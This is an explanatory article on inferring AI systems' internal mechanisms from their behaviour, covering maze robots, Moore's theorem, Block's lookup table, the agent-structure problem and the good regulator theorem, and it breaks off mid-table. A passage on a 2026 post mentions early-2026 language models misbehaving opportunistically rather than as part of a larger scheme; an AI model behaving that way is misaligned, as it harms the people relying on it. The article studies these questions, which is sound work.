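# Inferring Internal Mechanisms from the Behaviour of AI Systems

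## What it means to infer a mechanism from behaviour

Inferring a mechanism from behaviour means reasoning from what a system does to what it must contain. In artificial intelligence, the question is usually whether a trained network that performs well at some task must contain a model of its surroundings or a component that plans. Some researchers prove theorems that derive internal structure from competence, while others run experiments on a network's outputs or internal activity. Researchers in automata theory, control engineering and neuroscience faced versions of the same problem decades earlier.

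A robot that has escaped every maze its builders put it in may draw a map as it explores and use the map to plan a route. It may also just keep one hand on a wall as it walks. If every wall connects to the outer boundary, following one eventually leads to the exit, so the robot can escape all such mazes without storing anything about them.

A free-standing block of wall helps distinguish a wall follower from a robot with a map. A wall follower that starts with its hand on the block circles it forever, whereas a robot with a map can leave, so circling is strong evidence against a map. Escape is weaker evidence for one, because the Pledge algorithm can also get away from detached walls, using only a compass and a running total of the angles it turns. A robot using this algorithm heads in a fixed direction until something blocks it, then follows the obstacle with a hand on the wall, counting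 clockwise turns as positive and anticlockwise turns as negative. It leaves the wall when it faces the original direction again and the total is zero.

A system's *behaviour* is the outputs it produces in response to inputs. In this example, it is the turns the robot makes in the mazes it encounters. Its *policy* is the complete rule from inputs, or from whole histories of inputs, to actions, including the turns it would make in mazes it has never encountered. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes a policy as a probability distribution over actions, given the history so far and the task. A rule that always picks one action is a special case. The *mechanism* is the parts and operations inside the system that produce the behaviour, such as a map and a route-finder, or a hand and a rule for following walls.

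### From a sample to a policy, and from a policy to a mechanism

An experimenter cannot observe a policy directly, only a finite number of runs, and many policies agree on those runs but differ elsewhere. Edward Moore proved a precise version of this in 1956 for finite state machines, which have a finite list of internal states and a fixed rule for moving between them. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) presents the result as saying that, for any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, other machines would have given the same results, though some further experiment would tell them apart. This is because the rule the experimenter infers from the tests may be the complete rule of a small machine or part of the rule of a larger machine whose other states the tests never reached. Observation can therefore show that a machine has at least a certain number of states,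 but not that it has no more. For example, a robot with a clean record over a thousand mazes might contain a second routine that takes over in the next one.

Moore's theorem applies to a completely unknown machine. If an experimenter has grounds to assume that the machine has at most ten states and a fixed set of inputs and outputs, there are finitely many candidates, and tests can eliminate some of them. A policy or mechanism is *identifiable* when the data and stated assumptions like these determine it uniquely. Fields also stresses that the theorem is compatible with ordinary modelling and rules out only the further claim that a model of the observed system is complete.

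Even knowing a system's whole policy would not determine its mechanism. The web essay *Behavior versus structure* explains why in terms of mathematical functions. A function is a set of input-output pairs, and two functions are equal when their pairs are the same, whatever procedure generates them. So *x* + *x* and 2*x* are the same function calculated in different ways. Similarly, quicksort and bubble sort return the same sorted list by different steps. Running time would distinguish them on long lists, but only if it counts as part of the behaviour. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, use the philosophical term "multiple realizability" for the fact that very different mechanisms can carry out the same mapping from input to output.

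### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Let M be a mechanism a robot might have, such as a map, and B a behaviour, such as escaping every maze of some kind. M is *sufficient* for B if every robot with M shows B. M is *necessary* for B if every robot that shows B has M, which means that B is enough to establish M. Inferring M from B therefore requires M to be necessary for B, and this doesn't follow from M being sufficient.

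Building a system that works shows at most that its mechanism is sufficient for the behaviour. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) says the same of the classical results on acting under uncertainty. They show that an optimal controller can work from a belief state (a probability distribution over the situations the agent might be in), but they leave open whether a good controller has to compute one.

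The common error is to reason that the robot would get out if it had a map, and that because it did get out, it must have one. Logicians call this affirming the consequent. A broken lamp makes a room dark, but a room can also be dark because nobody has switched on a working lamp.

Guest and Martin find the error in neuroscience, where researchers often take a correlation between an artificial network and human brain scans as grounds for concluding that the network does what the brain does. They argue that nobody really believes the conditional behind this step, because nobody is willing to infer from a network's failure to process things as humans do that the correlation is absent. For example, networks mislabel certain subtly altered photographs that look normal to people, calling a panda a gibbon. If correlation with human data guaranteed human-like processing, researchers would have to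 deny the correlation when they saw this failure. Instead, they conclude that the network needs some modification.

Success doesn't prove that a robot has a map, but it can be evidence of one. Suppose a workshop builds map robots and wall followers in equal numbers and tests them in a maze with detached walls. Every map robot escapes, as do the quarter of wall followers that happen to start beside a wall joined to the boundary. A robot that passes then has a map with probability 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. In mazes without detached walls, both kinds always escape, so a pass leaves the probability at one half. If the workshop also builds Pledge robots in the same numbers, which have no map but always pass, the probability of a map after the harder test drops to 1/(1 + 1 + 0.25), about 0.44. The inference therefore depends on having a
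 complete list of rival mechanisms, and nobody has one for a large neural network.

### How far a claim of necessity reaches

We also need to say which robots the claim "success requires a map" covers. Four ranges of robots are worth distinguishing, and a claim about each needs different evidence.

The widest claim covers **all possible systems**. Only a proof can establish such a claim, and a single counterexample disproves it. The wall follower, for example, disproves the claim that every robot able to escape fully connected mazes has a map. Researchers call proofs that infer a system's structure from its performance selection theorems, and each must specify a performance standard and a class of systems or environments. The LessWrong post *robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, for instance, proves that finite state machine policies meeting certain robustness criteria share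 a structural feature. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) claim that any agent that performs well enough across a range of goals has a world model encoded in its policy, whatever its training or architecture. However, a system need not use such a model to produce its actions.

A claim about **all systems of feasible size** excludes mechanisms too big for any real memory, since an engineer may not care about a counterexample that no one could build. The usual example is a lookup table, which stores ready-made outputs. The post *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* argues that a table with enough entries needs a longer program than computing the function would. To support a claim of this kind, one calculates how large the smallest system without M would have to be and compares that with the memory available.

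Claims about **the systems that training tends to produce** are statistical. *Agent structure problem*, a web page on a conjecture in the theory of agents, states the claim in probabilistic form: a system with agent-like behaviour *probably* has agent-like structure. This probability requires a distribution over systems, which a training procedure supplies. A mechanism without M, even a small and buildable one, does not weaken the claim if training almost never arrives at it, but a shortcut that training finds easily weakens it a great deal. The theoretical paper *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) ties whether a network learns a world model to how a bias towards low complexity, the choice of training task, and the network's architecture interact. Evidence for these statistical claims comes from such theory and from examining many separately trained networks, and a single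 exception does not refute them.

A claim about **this one system** needs evidence from that system. Statistics on other robots cannot settle whether the robot on the bench escapes because of a map. To find out, someone has to open it, alter the map, and see whether its route changes to match. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn against two shortcuts. One is to assume that a network uses any information that can be read out of its internal activity, when later computations may not draw on it. The other is to infer what a component does from the change in behaviour when it is disabled, which shows only that the component matters. The size of that change can also mislead, because the remaining components sometimes partly compensate for the disabled one.

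If there is a proof about all possible systems, it also applies to the systems in any narrower range that meet its performance standard. A result about a narrower range does not carry over to a wider one. For example, finding a map inside one robot, however well documented, does not rule out another robot that navigates by following walls.

### A door with two states

"Map" and "plan" are loose words, so researchers replace them with more precise terms, which can be defined using a very small environment. In this environment, a door is either shut or open, and at each step a robot can push it or wait.

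| Door now | Action | Chance it is open next | Chance it is shut next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shut | Push | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shut | Wait | 0 | 1 |
| Open | Push | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Open | Wait | 0.9 | 0.1 |

These numbers make up the environment's *transition function*, which gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action taken. In symbols, P(open | shut, push) = 0.8.

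In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn to act from rewards, a *world model* usually means an internal structure that predicts the next state for each available action. Richens and colleagues require only an approximation of the transition function with bounded error. A robot that stores 0.75 when the true value is 0.8 has an error of 0.05 on that entry. A *state representation* is an internal encoding of the environment's current state, without the rules for how it changes. One bit is enough to represent whether the door is open or shut, but it carries no information about what pushing the door would do.

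*Planning* is choosing an action by evaluating the predicted results of alternatives. For example, a planning robot might have the goal of having a door open at the next step. When the door is shut, it predicts a 0.8 probability of meeting the goal if it pushes and 0 if it waits, so it pushes. When the door is open, the probabilities are 0.3 for pushing and 0.9 for waiting, so it waits. A simpler robot has the rule "if shut, push; if open, wait" built into its circuits. It has a state representation but no transition function, so it has no predicted results to compare. Both robots have the same policy for this goal, so no number of trials with this goal can distinguish them by their actions.

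Scoring either robot takes some care, because even the best policy fails to open a shut door one time in five. The *failure rate*, δ, is a shortfall against the best possible policy. Nayebi, who calls it normalized regret, defines it for a single decision as

δ = 1 − V/V*,

where V is the agent's probability of success and V* the highest probability that any policy could reach. A robot that pushes a shut door three times out of four, and otherwise waits, succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Its δ is 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25. A robot that always pushes a shut door has a δ of zero, for all its failures.

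When the standard covers many goals, δ is the largest shortfall among them, so the choice of goals matters a great deal. A robot that pushes at every step, whatever the door is doing, is optimal for the goal "open after one step" when the door starts shut. For the longer goal "open after one step and still open after two", the best policy pushes and then waits, and succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Constant pushing succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, which is two thirds less than the best policy, so the robot's δ over the two goals is two thirds. This robot has no state representation, but trials with only the one-step goal from a shut door would never have revealed that.

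### Rival uses of "world model"

Some of the disagreement over whether AI systems have world models comes from the term itself. Suppose the cheaper door robot works out from a camera image whether the door is shut. It has no world model by the usual definition in reinforcement learning, but it probably has one by the definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025). That definition requires a simple function, such as a linear one, from the network's internal activity to a simplified description of the world. It deliberately leaves out any ability to simulate actions. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network contains the machine's position on a floor plan. The paper also adds conditions to exclude trivial cases. One is that a world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function of the raw input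 gives the same description, so a door robot with a sensor that directly reports "open" or "shut" would not qualify.

Richens and colleagues distinguish their use of "world model" from work that applies the term to representations of the state alone. The survey *World Models* (2026) similarly defines a world model in terms of how an environment evolves and how that evolution depends on an agent's actions. Zhu finds the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and defines it broadly enough to cover both uses, as a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. The camera robot does have a world model under Zhu's definition.

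The term "world model" has more than one meaning, so a study that extracts board positions from a game-playing network and a theorem that recovers transition probabilities from a policy can both be right about world models without sharing a finding. Li and colleagues report that they could not tell what the participants in some heated conversations were arguing about.

### Why the answer matters

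A system's mechanism matters mainly because it affects how the system behaves on inputs that weren't tested. Li and colleagues think the crucial question is often whether good performance will extend beyond the test conditions. If the two door robots are given a new goal, to have the door shut, the planner needs no further training. When the door is open, its stored numbers are 0.7 for pushing and 0.1 for waiting, so it pushes. The robot with the fixed rule keeps opening the door.

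A general mechanism also has limits. If someone oils the hinges, the stored probabilities go out of date and the planner makes mistakes until it revises them. A system with no world model may still do well on new cases, as the wall follower does in every new maze whose walls all connect. But its past success gives no reason to expect it to succeed in mazes whose walls don't all connect. *Behavior versus structure* applies this point to safety, arguing that an AI system's internal structure determines on which inputs it would act dangerously, and that those may include inputs no tester has tried.

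## Lookup tables and the argument from size

The simplest way to produce a behaviour without the expected mechanism is to store every answer in advance. The philosopher Ned Block built a well-known argument on such a lookup table, and researchers who study real systems have since tried to say when they can ignore it.

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues against the view that intelligence is just a matter of behaving, or being able to behave, in a certain way. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than others. He starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's 200-line imitation of a psychiatrist, which picked out words like "father" and returned stock questions, did remarkably well in short conversations.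 So Block removes the judge and grants that a "sensible" reply can be defined without circularity. He also allows the definition to count what a system is able to do, so that an intelligent person who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid still qualifies. Intelligence then becomes the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, which covers every conversation the system could have and so concerns its whole policy rather than a sample of its behaviour.

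Block's argument against the definition has four premises:

1. English has finitely many words and people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite.
2. A very large and clever team could in principle list every such conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible.
3. A simple device could converse by searching the list. When someone types sentence A, the device finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the person answers with C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can therefore reply sensibly to anything.
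4. The device does not think. Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster" and credits its wit to the programmers.

It follows that being able to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. Block calls the second claim psychologism.

The premise that the device doesn't think is the easiest to dispute, since a critic could say that Block is just redefining "intelligent". He answers with the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learns of the trick stops treating his games as evidence of genius, so our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows that performance can mislead. Copying isn't essential to the point. Block adds in a footnote that a table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because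 its processing would be just as elementary. A peer-reviewed reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, traces the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour instead of its internal processes. If that is right, the machine isn't a case of intelligent behaviour without intelligence.

The argument is stronger when the missing mechanism is a world model. A maze robot could store a turn for every possible history of camera images, and nothing else. Whether such a robot thinks is debatable, but it would have no component that predicts where a turn would take it.

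### What the table refutes

Block extends his machine from typing to all behaviour. An intelligent Martian could have eyes that deliver a series of black-and-white dot pictures, and there are finitely many such series of a given length. The same is true of any senses with finite resolution. So a table could in principle produce any behaviour of limited duration, which means that not every possible system needs a working model or planner to produce such behaviour.

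A time limit on the Turing test is reasonable because people have limits too, and nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. Block accepts that human language abilities may have no upper bound under some idealization, such as unlimited memory. But he points out that stating this idealization requires talking about internal mechanisms, which a behaviourist cannot do.

The table is a counterexample to the claim that the system itself must contain a working world model. It doesn't refute the weaker claim in Richens and colleagues' theorem, which concerns a model that someone could calculate from a policy. A table with the same policy would yield the same model.

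Block's argument also doesn't establish which mechanisms intelligent systems have. He insists that he has excluded only one kind of processing, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent because they reasoned quite differently from us. He also leaves open which mechanisms are likely in systems that someone could actually build or train.

### Counting the entries

The usual reply to Block is that the table would not fit anywhere. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 50,000 possible tokens and inputs of 100 tokens, the number of different inputs is

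50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

The observable universe is usually estimated to contain about 10⁸⁰ atoms, too few to store a table with an entry for each input.

The memory of a large model is a more useful comparison. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each come to 16 trillion bits. Storing a one-token answer takes about 16 bits, so the memory could hold at most about a trillion answers, assuming that looking them up took no space. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is enough for every two-token input (2.5 billion) but not for every three-token input (125 trillion).

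Most strings of 100 tokens are gibberish, and a table could skip them. Block's figures give a rough idea of how much smaller the table would be. He cites an estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. There would then be 10⁷⁵ sensible messages of five such sentences. Leaving out the gibberish takes almost 400 zeros off the number of entries, but the table is still far too big.

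This calculation is about a whole policy, whereas an experimenter has only a finite sample. A table that covers a thousand test questions needs only a thousand entries and would fit on a phone. The argument from size therefore requires a reason to think the system would also do well on untested inputs. Drawing the test inputs at random, after the system's memory is fixed, provides one. If the draw is uniform over 10⁷⁵ messages, the probability that a drawn message is in a table of a trillion entries is at most 10⁻⁶³. A few good answers that the system could not have guessed are then enough to rule the table out. Real questions are much less evenly spread because people often ask the same things, and a system may have stored answers to the popular ones.

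Block anticipates the objection from size. He estimates 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour-long test, but replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. This works as a defence of his conclusion, but it also means that the conclusion has little bearing on engineering. He also tries to make the machine more practical. Storing the conversations as a tree avoids repeating their shared openings, and a machine that only had to match an ordinary, easily bored person could use fewer branches and some of Weizenbaum's tricks. But he admits that these measures only postpone the explosion in size.

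Block's sharper reply is that a definition of intelligence with a size limit built in accepts psychologism, because it puts a condition on internal processing. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid exponentially growing searches, so one such definition would be replying sensibly without that growth. Block is right, and anyone inferring a mechanism can agree with him, because the inference then rests on the behaviour together with how much the hardware can store.

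### A shorter program, but which one?

Alfred Harwood's 2025 post *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* makes the size comparison in terms of program length. To add any two whole numbers from 0 to 999, a lookup table needs a million entries of 11 bits each, or 11 million bits, while a program that carries out the addition might need a few thousand bits. If the numbers go up to 999,999, the table grows to a trillion entries, each of them longer, and the adding program hardly changes. If a fixed program can compute a function on inputs of every size, a table for that function becomes longer than the program once it has enough entries.

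The argument from size depends on the function having a short rule. There are so few short programs that fewer than one in 500 tables of a given size has an equivalent program at least ten bits shorter, so a table of random answers usually can't be usefully compressed. Competent behaviour in an orderly environment probably can be, but its compressibility comes from the environment and the task, and the argument has to assume it.

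Even if a system is too small to be a table and must be running some shorter program, it need not have a world model, as the door robot shows. In that environment, a push usually changes the door's state and waiting usually leaves it as it was. Suppose the robot receives a list of the states the door should be in at each of the next 30 steps, such as "open, open, shut". There are over a billion such lists, so a table with a row for each would be large. Yet a one-line program does as well as possible on all of them: push if the door is not in the state wanted next, and otherwise wait. This is optimal because pushing gives the best chance of changing the door's state, waiting gives the best chance of keeping it as it is, and later steps matter only if the current one succeeds.

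A robot running this rule has a failure rate of zero on more than a billion goals and stores no transition probabilities. Someone who studied the rule could work out that pushing is more likely than waiting to change the door, but not that a push opens a shut door with probability 0.8. The planner from the same example needs the four rows of the transition function and a procedure for comparing them, so its program is longer, and a preference for short programs if anything favours the rule. This changes when the best action depends on the size of the probabilities, as it does for the goals that Richens and colleagues' theorem relies on.

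Ruling out a lookup table is also far from enough to show that a network *uses* a world model, as Li and colleagues define it. They require that the network's calculation can be split into two stages, one that computes the simplified state of the world and another that computes the output from that state. We can't tell whether a program has these stages from the fact that it is short.

Block describes an alternative to the table, a computer that imitates a person by calculating the movements of all the particles in that person's body. The computer may never face an exponential search, since it can keep solving the same equations however long the imitation lasts. It certainly contains a predictive model of a human body. Whether it also contains a model of the person's surroundings depends on what is in the simulated brain.

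### Do infeasible tables force a system to model?

In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion from the size of lookup tables. Their main argument is that an agent must copy information to build a world model and compare actions, but quantum mechanics forbids perfect copying of unknown states. They also consider whether a lookup table could replace the world model.

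They suppose a function *f* that takes a description of the environment and returns the action with the best outcome, as measured by a quantity Q. In their example, someone decides whether to walk to campus or take the bus, and Q combines staying dry, getting exercise and arriving on time. They consider a lookup table infeasible because it would need an entry for every variation in weather, bus reliability, timing and goals. They infer that *f* must encode how Q changes under different actions, and so must already contain a structure that predicts each action's outcome.

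The last step doesn't follow. A system can pick the better of two actions without estimating what either would bring. Adlam and colleagues give getting wet a value of −10 and exercise a value of +5, so if the probability of rain is *p*, walking is worth 5 − 10*p*. If the bus is worth 0, a figure added here for illustration, the best policy is to walk whenever *p* is below one half. A device that compares the forecast with 0.5 makes the best choice for every possible forecast, yet it stores only that one number and doesn't predict the results of either action. An observer could write down the function from actions to values of Q, but the device doesn't need to calculate it.

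Adlam and colleagues are more convincing when they discuss how systems cope with change. If the fare doubles, or the person starts to care about saving money, the device's threshold is wrong and it has no way to work out a new one, whereas a system that predicts consequences can recalculate. They expect a table-like system to interpolate between familiar cases, which works badly when features of the environment interact in unexpected ways. This is a good reason to expect modelling in a system that handles many kinds of novelty well, but it shows only that modelling is likely. They also concede that in ordinary, non-quantum systems the distinction between modelling and matching to similar cases is a matter of degree. For neural networks they rely on Richens and colleagues, who establish that a model is encoded but not that the network uses it.

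### The agent-structure problem

Some researchers want a theorem that would close this gap. Scott Garrabrant posed the question on the forum LessWrong in August 2019, in the post "Does Agent-like Behavior Imply Agent-like Architecture?", and *Agent structure problem* lists the main attempts since. His answer to lookup tables doesn't depend on their size. He allowed that the agent might be in the table's causal history instead of inside the table. Block's machine fits, since its programmers thought of every reply. The table that arises by chance doesn't fit, but it is very unlikely to occur.

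John Wentworth, a researcher who works on mathematical theories of agents, set out a more definite version in 2022. Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, starts from a statement by Thomas Kwa, who had offered $5,000 for a proof. With a correction that Wentworth added, it runs as follows:

- **Premise:** a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a relatively small part of their possible states.
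- **Conclusion:** the system very probably has an internal world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the size of the model, the optimization power or some similar quantity increases.

A search process, in Wentworth's sense, takes in a problem from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. It must be a separate part that exchanges only problems and plans with the rest of the system, apart from noise, but it doesn't have to work by listing every action and checking the results. The world model must also be a separate part, which takes in observations and answers the search process's queries.

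Wentworth says in advance that he would not accept a proof that a system behaves *as if* it had a world model, because the conclusion must be about the system's structure. The setting must also be rich enough to represent everyday life, which rules out a theorem about environments with no hidden state. He asks more of a disproof, which has to work in every realistic setting, since a counterexample in one framework may only show that the framework was badly chosen.

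Readers of his post offered counterexamples anyway. A virus steers a whole population towards coughing, and a computer with a timed exploit takes over machines across the internet, although neither has a model or a plan. Other readers replied that neither does so *robustly*, because people develop immunity and engineers patch the flaw. This is a reasonable defence, but it depends heavily on the word "robustly", which nobody has defined. If it means "in the way that only a system with a model could", the statement will be true by definition and uninformative. Another reader argued that modelling and planning might be too entangled to count as separate parts, which would affect whether behaviour can reveal planning.

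*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) describes what a theorem about agent structure might look like. Altair imagines running every system in some class in every environment in another class, then discarding the systems that perform badly. Lookup tables would remain, because a table can copy the behaviour of any system that performs well. He therefore also discards systems whose descriptions are too long. The environments have to be varied, because a system that only follows walls would pass if they were all mazes without loops.

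His proposal comes to this. Consider the systems whose description takes at most L bits and whose performance after T steps is within ε of the ideal. Give each system *s* a degree of agent structure A(*s*), from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent with a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values. One would like a function *g* such that

A(*s*) ≥ *g*(L, T, ε)

for every system that remains, where *g* approaches 1 as T grows, ε shrinks and L comes down. L must not drop below the length of an actual agent, or there may be no good performers left. Someone who knew how big a trained model was, how long it had run and how well it had done could then calculate the least agent structure it must have.

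If *g* is always 0, the inequality is true but useless, so it needs a better *g*. Altair doesn't claim to have one. He says his statement is not yet even a conjecture, because most of its terms lack definitions. A is probably the hardest to define. It would have to give the same score to quicksort written in two programming styles, and a sensible score to a system that combines stored answers, fixed rules and a small model. Altair also accepts that a family of systems might perform perfectly in the limit with no agent structure, and says he would find a disproof as exciting as a proof.

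Nobody in this line of work has proved the general claim. *Agent structure problem*, last edited in March 2026, still describes it as a question. A bound on length won't be enough, because it rules out lookup tables but not short rules like the one-line door rule. A theorem also has to specify environments and goals so varied that no short rule without a model does well on all of them.

### What training tends to produce

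For trained systems, the more practical question is which of the possible mechanisms training is likely to find. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) proposes that a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. Such a model isn't strictly a lookup table, because it has to work out which tasks are similar, and that could take a lot of computation. The theory predicts that the rarity of a task should do more to explain success for language models than for people. The standard example compares chess with "chmess", a version of chess with altered rules. A fair test would need a measure of similarity chosen before seeing the results. Otherwise a defender could attribute any surprising success to some similar task in the training data.

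*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, tries to explain why language models became very capable without pursuing goals as relentlessly as people in 2019 would have predicted. It proposes that a model contains an enormous number of small circuits, each of which carries out a short computation, overlapping in the same neurons. Some quick, highly parallel process then selects the circuits for the case at hand. The circuits have to be shallow because a network has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token. In GPT-3, for instance, each large matrix multiplication adds only 13 or 14 steps of depth.

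The post's evidence is mostly an impression of how the models of early 2026 behaved. When they failed, they seemed to try one strategy after another without using the details of each failure to plan better. Their misbehaviour looked opportunistic rather than part of a larger scheme. Even if this impression was accurate, it would also support many other explanations, and later models may behave differently.

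Some readers disputed the claim that, because each token carries only about ten bits, a model can pass very little information from one step to the next. They pointed out that later steps can also draw on the network's internal activity at earlier ones. Another reader noted that shallow circuits, suitably combined, can carry out any program, just as simple logic gates can. This objection seems the most serious here, because it means that the post's picture doesn't exclude a world model, which could itself consist of many shallow circuits. The post also explicitly leaves open the effect of "chains of thought", the intermediate text that models write before answering, which allows much longer computations.

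One commenter speculated, without reporting an experiment, that training might favour narrow circuits because gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network to do better on individual examples and averages the adjustments. Evolution, by contrast, selects organisms on their success over a whole lifetime, which might give general-purpose abilities more of an advantage.

Zhang and colleagues, in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, prove a more favourable result under strong assumptions. They use "world model" to mean a state representation that recovers the hidden variables behind the data, not a model of how actions change things. They assume that hidden variables **z** produce observations **x** through a reversible function, and that all the variables take the values +1 or −1. A network could solve a task directly from **x**, or first recover **z** and work from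 that. The two solutions behave identically on the training data, so we can't tell from performance on that data which one the network learned.

Zhang and colleagues break the tie by assuming that training produces the simplest solution. Any function of such variables can be written as a sum of products, like *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + *x*₄, and they measure its complexity by the number of variables in the longest product, here 3. For a solution in stages, they add up the complexities of its parts.

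For a single task, the direct solution is never more complex than one that goes through a representation of the hidden variables, so the bias towards simplicity doesn't favour learning one. With many tasks, the representation adds to the network's complexity only once, and every task can use it. Zhang and colleagues prove that sharing the representation is simpler overall if it reduces the complexity of the individual tasks' solutions by a total of more than *d*², where *d* is the number of hidden variables. With 10 hidden variables and a reduction of 2 per task, for example, 51 tasks are enough.

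This shows that *some* representation is useful, but that representation might scramble the hidden variables. If the tasks are a uniform sample of all possible tasks, then in the long run every representation that retains the information is equally complex, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer the true variables. But if the sample even slightly favours tasks that are simple in terms of the true variables, the simplest solution recovers those variables exactly, apart from their order and sign.

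The proof requires an unlimited number of tasks, a perfect solution to each, and a training process that finds the exact minimum of this particular measure of complexity. It also requires some chance of tasks whose answer is a hidden variable, though Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this condition is often unnecessary. They also prove that if a network's building blocks give the wrong functions low complexity, the simplest solution can be a scrambled representation. No actual language model meets all these conditions, so the result can't show that any language model has a world model. It does give a reason to think that training on many structured tasks makes a world model more likely, and that training on a single task may not.

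Zhang and colleagues also show that the two solutions can behave differently when only a few of the hidden variables are ever −1 at the same time in training, but testing covers all combinations. They prove that, for certain complex tasks, a network with the true variables can achieve zero test error, while the simplest direct solution has a mean squared error above 1, even though both had perfect scores in training. In small experiments, they altered the activation functions of a network that predicts the paths of moving objects. The altered network and the original both fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the altered one made smaller errors with new speeds and sizes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it had better captured the laws of motion, which is a probable inference from behaviour to mechanism.

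### How far one result should move us

A made-up example shows how to weigh such evidence. Suppose we are unsure whether a chess-playing network has a world model or a collection of heuristics, meaning rules of thumb that work in familiar positions. We test it on a version of chess with one altered rule. The numbers here are illustrative: we think it would play well with probability 0.9 if it had a world model and 0.3 if it had only heuristics. If it does play well, Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by the ratio of these probabilities:

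posterior odds = prior odds × 0.9/0.3 = prior odds × 3.

Even odds become 3 to 1 in favour of a world model, which is a probability of 0.75. Had the network played badly, the ratio would have been 0.1/0.7 and the odds would have become 7 to 1 in favour of heuristics.

The starting odds matter as much as the test. If nine out of ten networks trained in this way end up with heuristics, the odds start at 1 to 9 and a good result only brings them to 1 to 3. Theories of training are relevant to the inference because they are mainly about what the starting odds should be.

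Ordinary chess would have been as poor a test as a maze without detached walls. If both kinds of network play it well with probability 0.95, the likelihood ratio is 1 and good play doesn't change the odds. Repeating the test doesn't help, because each game multiplies the odds by 1. Repeating the test with the altered rule can be misleading. A second success would bring even odds to 9 to 1 if the two results were independent under each hypothesis. But if one lucky heuristic handles both versions, the second success was nearly certain after the first and adds almost no evidence.

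The same calculation applies to lookup tables. Suppose we start with equal probabilities for a table, heuristics and a world model, and the network then plays well from randomly chosen positions that no table of the network's size could cover. If heuristics and a world model would each produce such play with probability 0.9, the table is ruled out and the probability of a world model rises from a third to a half, but the probability of heuristics rises equally, so the odds between the two are unchanged.

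## What the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle prove

Psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists often cite two results from the 1970s as proof that successful behaviour requires an internal model. The good regulator theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, and the internal model principle comes from control engineering. Both are selection theorems, but they require very little of a "model", which limits what they establish.

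### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, wanted to show that regulation requires building a model. Their set-up has a system S, a regulator R and an outcome Z. At an airport, for example, S covers the positions of the aircraft and the fuel in their tanks, R is what happens in the control tower, and Z is the resulting event, good or bad. The outcome is a fixed function of the other two, Z = ψ(R, S). The states of the system occur with fixed probabilities, and the probabilities p(R | S) describe how the regulator acts in each state.

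A regulator is successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Because entropy measures only consistency, a regulator could minimize it by producing the same bad outcome every time, as Imran Thobani (2024) notes in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*.

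The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that in some state *s* the regulator sometimes takes action *r*₁, which leads to outcome *z*₁, and sometimes takes *r*₂, which leads to a different outcome, *z*₂.
2. If *z*₁ is at least as likely overall as *z*₂, taking *r*₁ more often and *r*₂ less often makes the two outcomes more unequal. This always lowers the entropy.
3. A regulator that mixes the two actions therefore can't be optimal. In any given state, all the actions that an optimal regulator ever takes must lead to the same outcome.
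4. We can then pick one of those actions for each state and always use it, without changing the outcomes. This gives a function from system states to actions.

The first three steps apply to every optimal regulator, but the fourth describes a change that someone could make to one. Conant and Ashby call the result the simplest optimal regulator, and they count it as a model because its actions are a function of the system's states. They acknowledge that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, and call these "unnecessarily complex". So they don't prove their title's claim that every good regulator must be a model. By "simple" they mean free of unnecessary randomness, which is different from having a short program. Thobani points out that a regulator without noise might take more work to build than a noisy one.

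### Two versions of a three-state system

Suppose the system's state S is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and the regulator's action R can also be 0, 1 or 2. The outcome is the remainder when S + R is divided by 3.

| Action | Outcome if S = 0 | Outcome if S = 1 | Outcome if S = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
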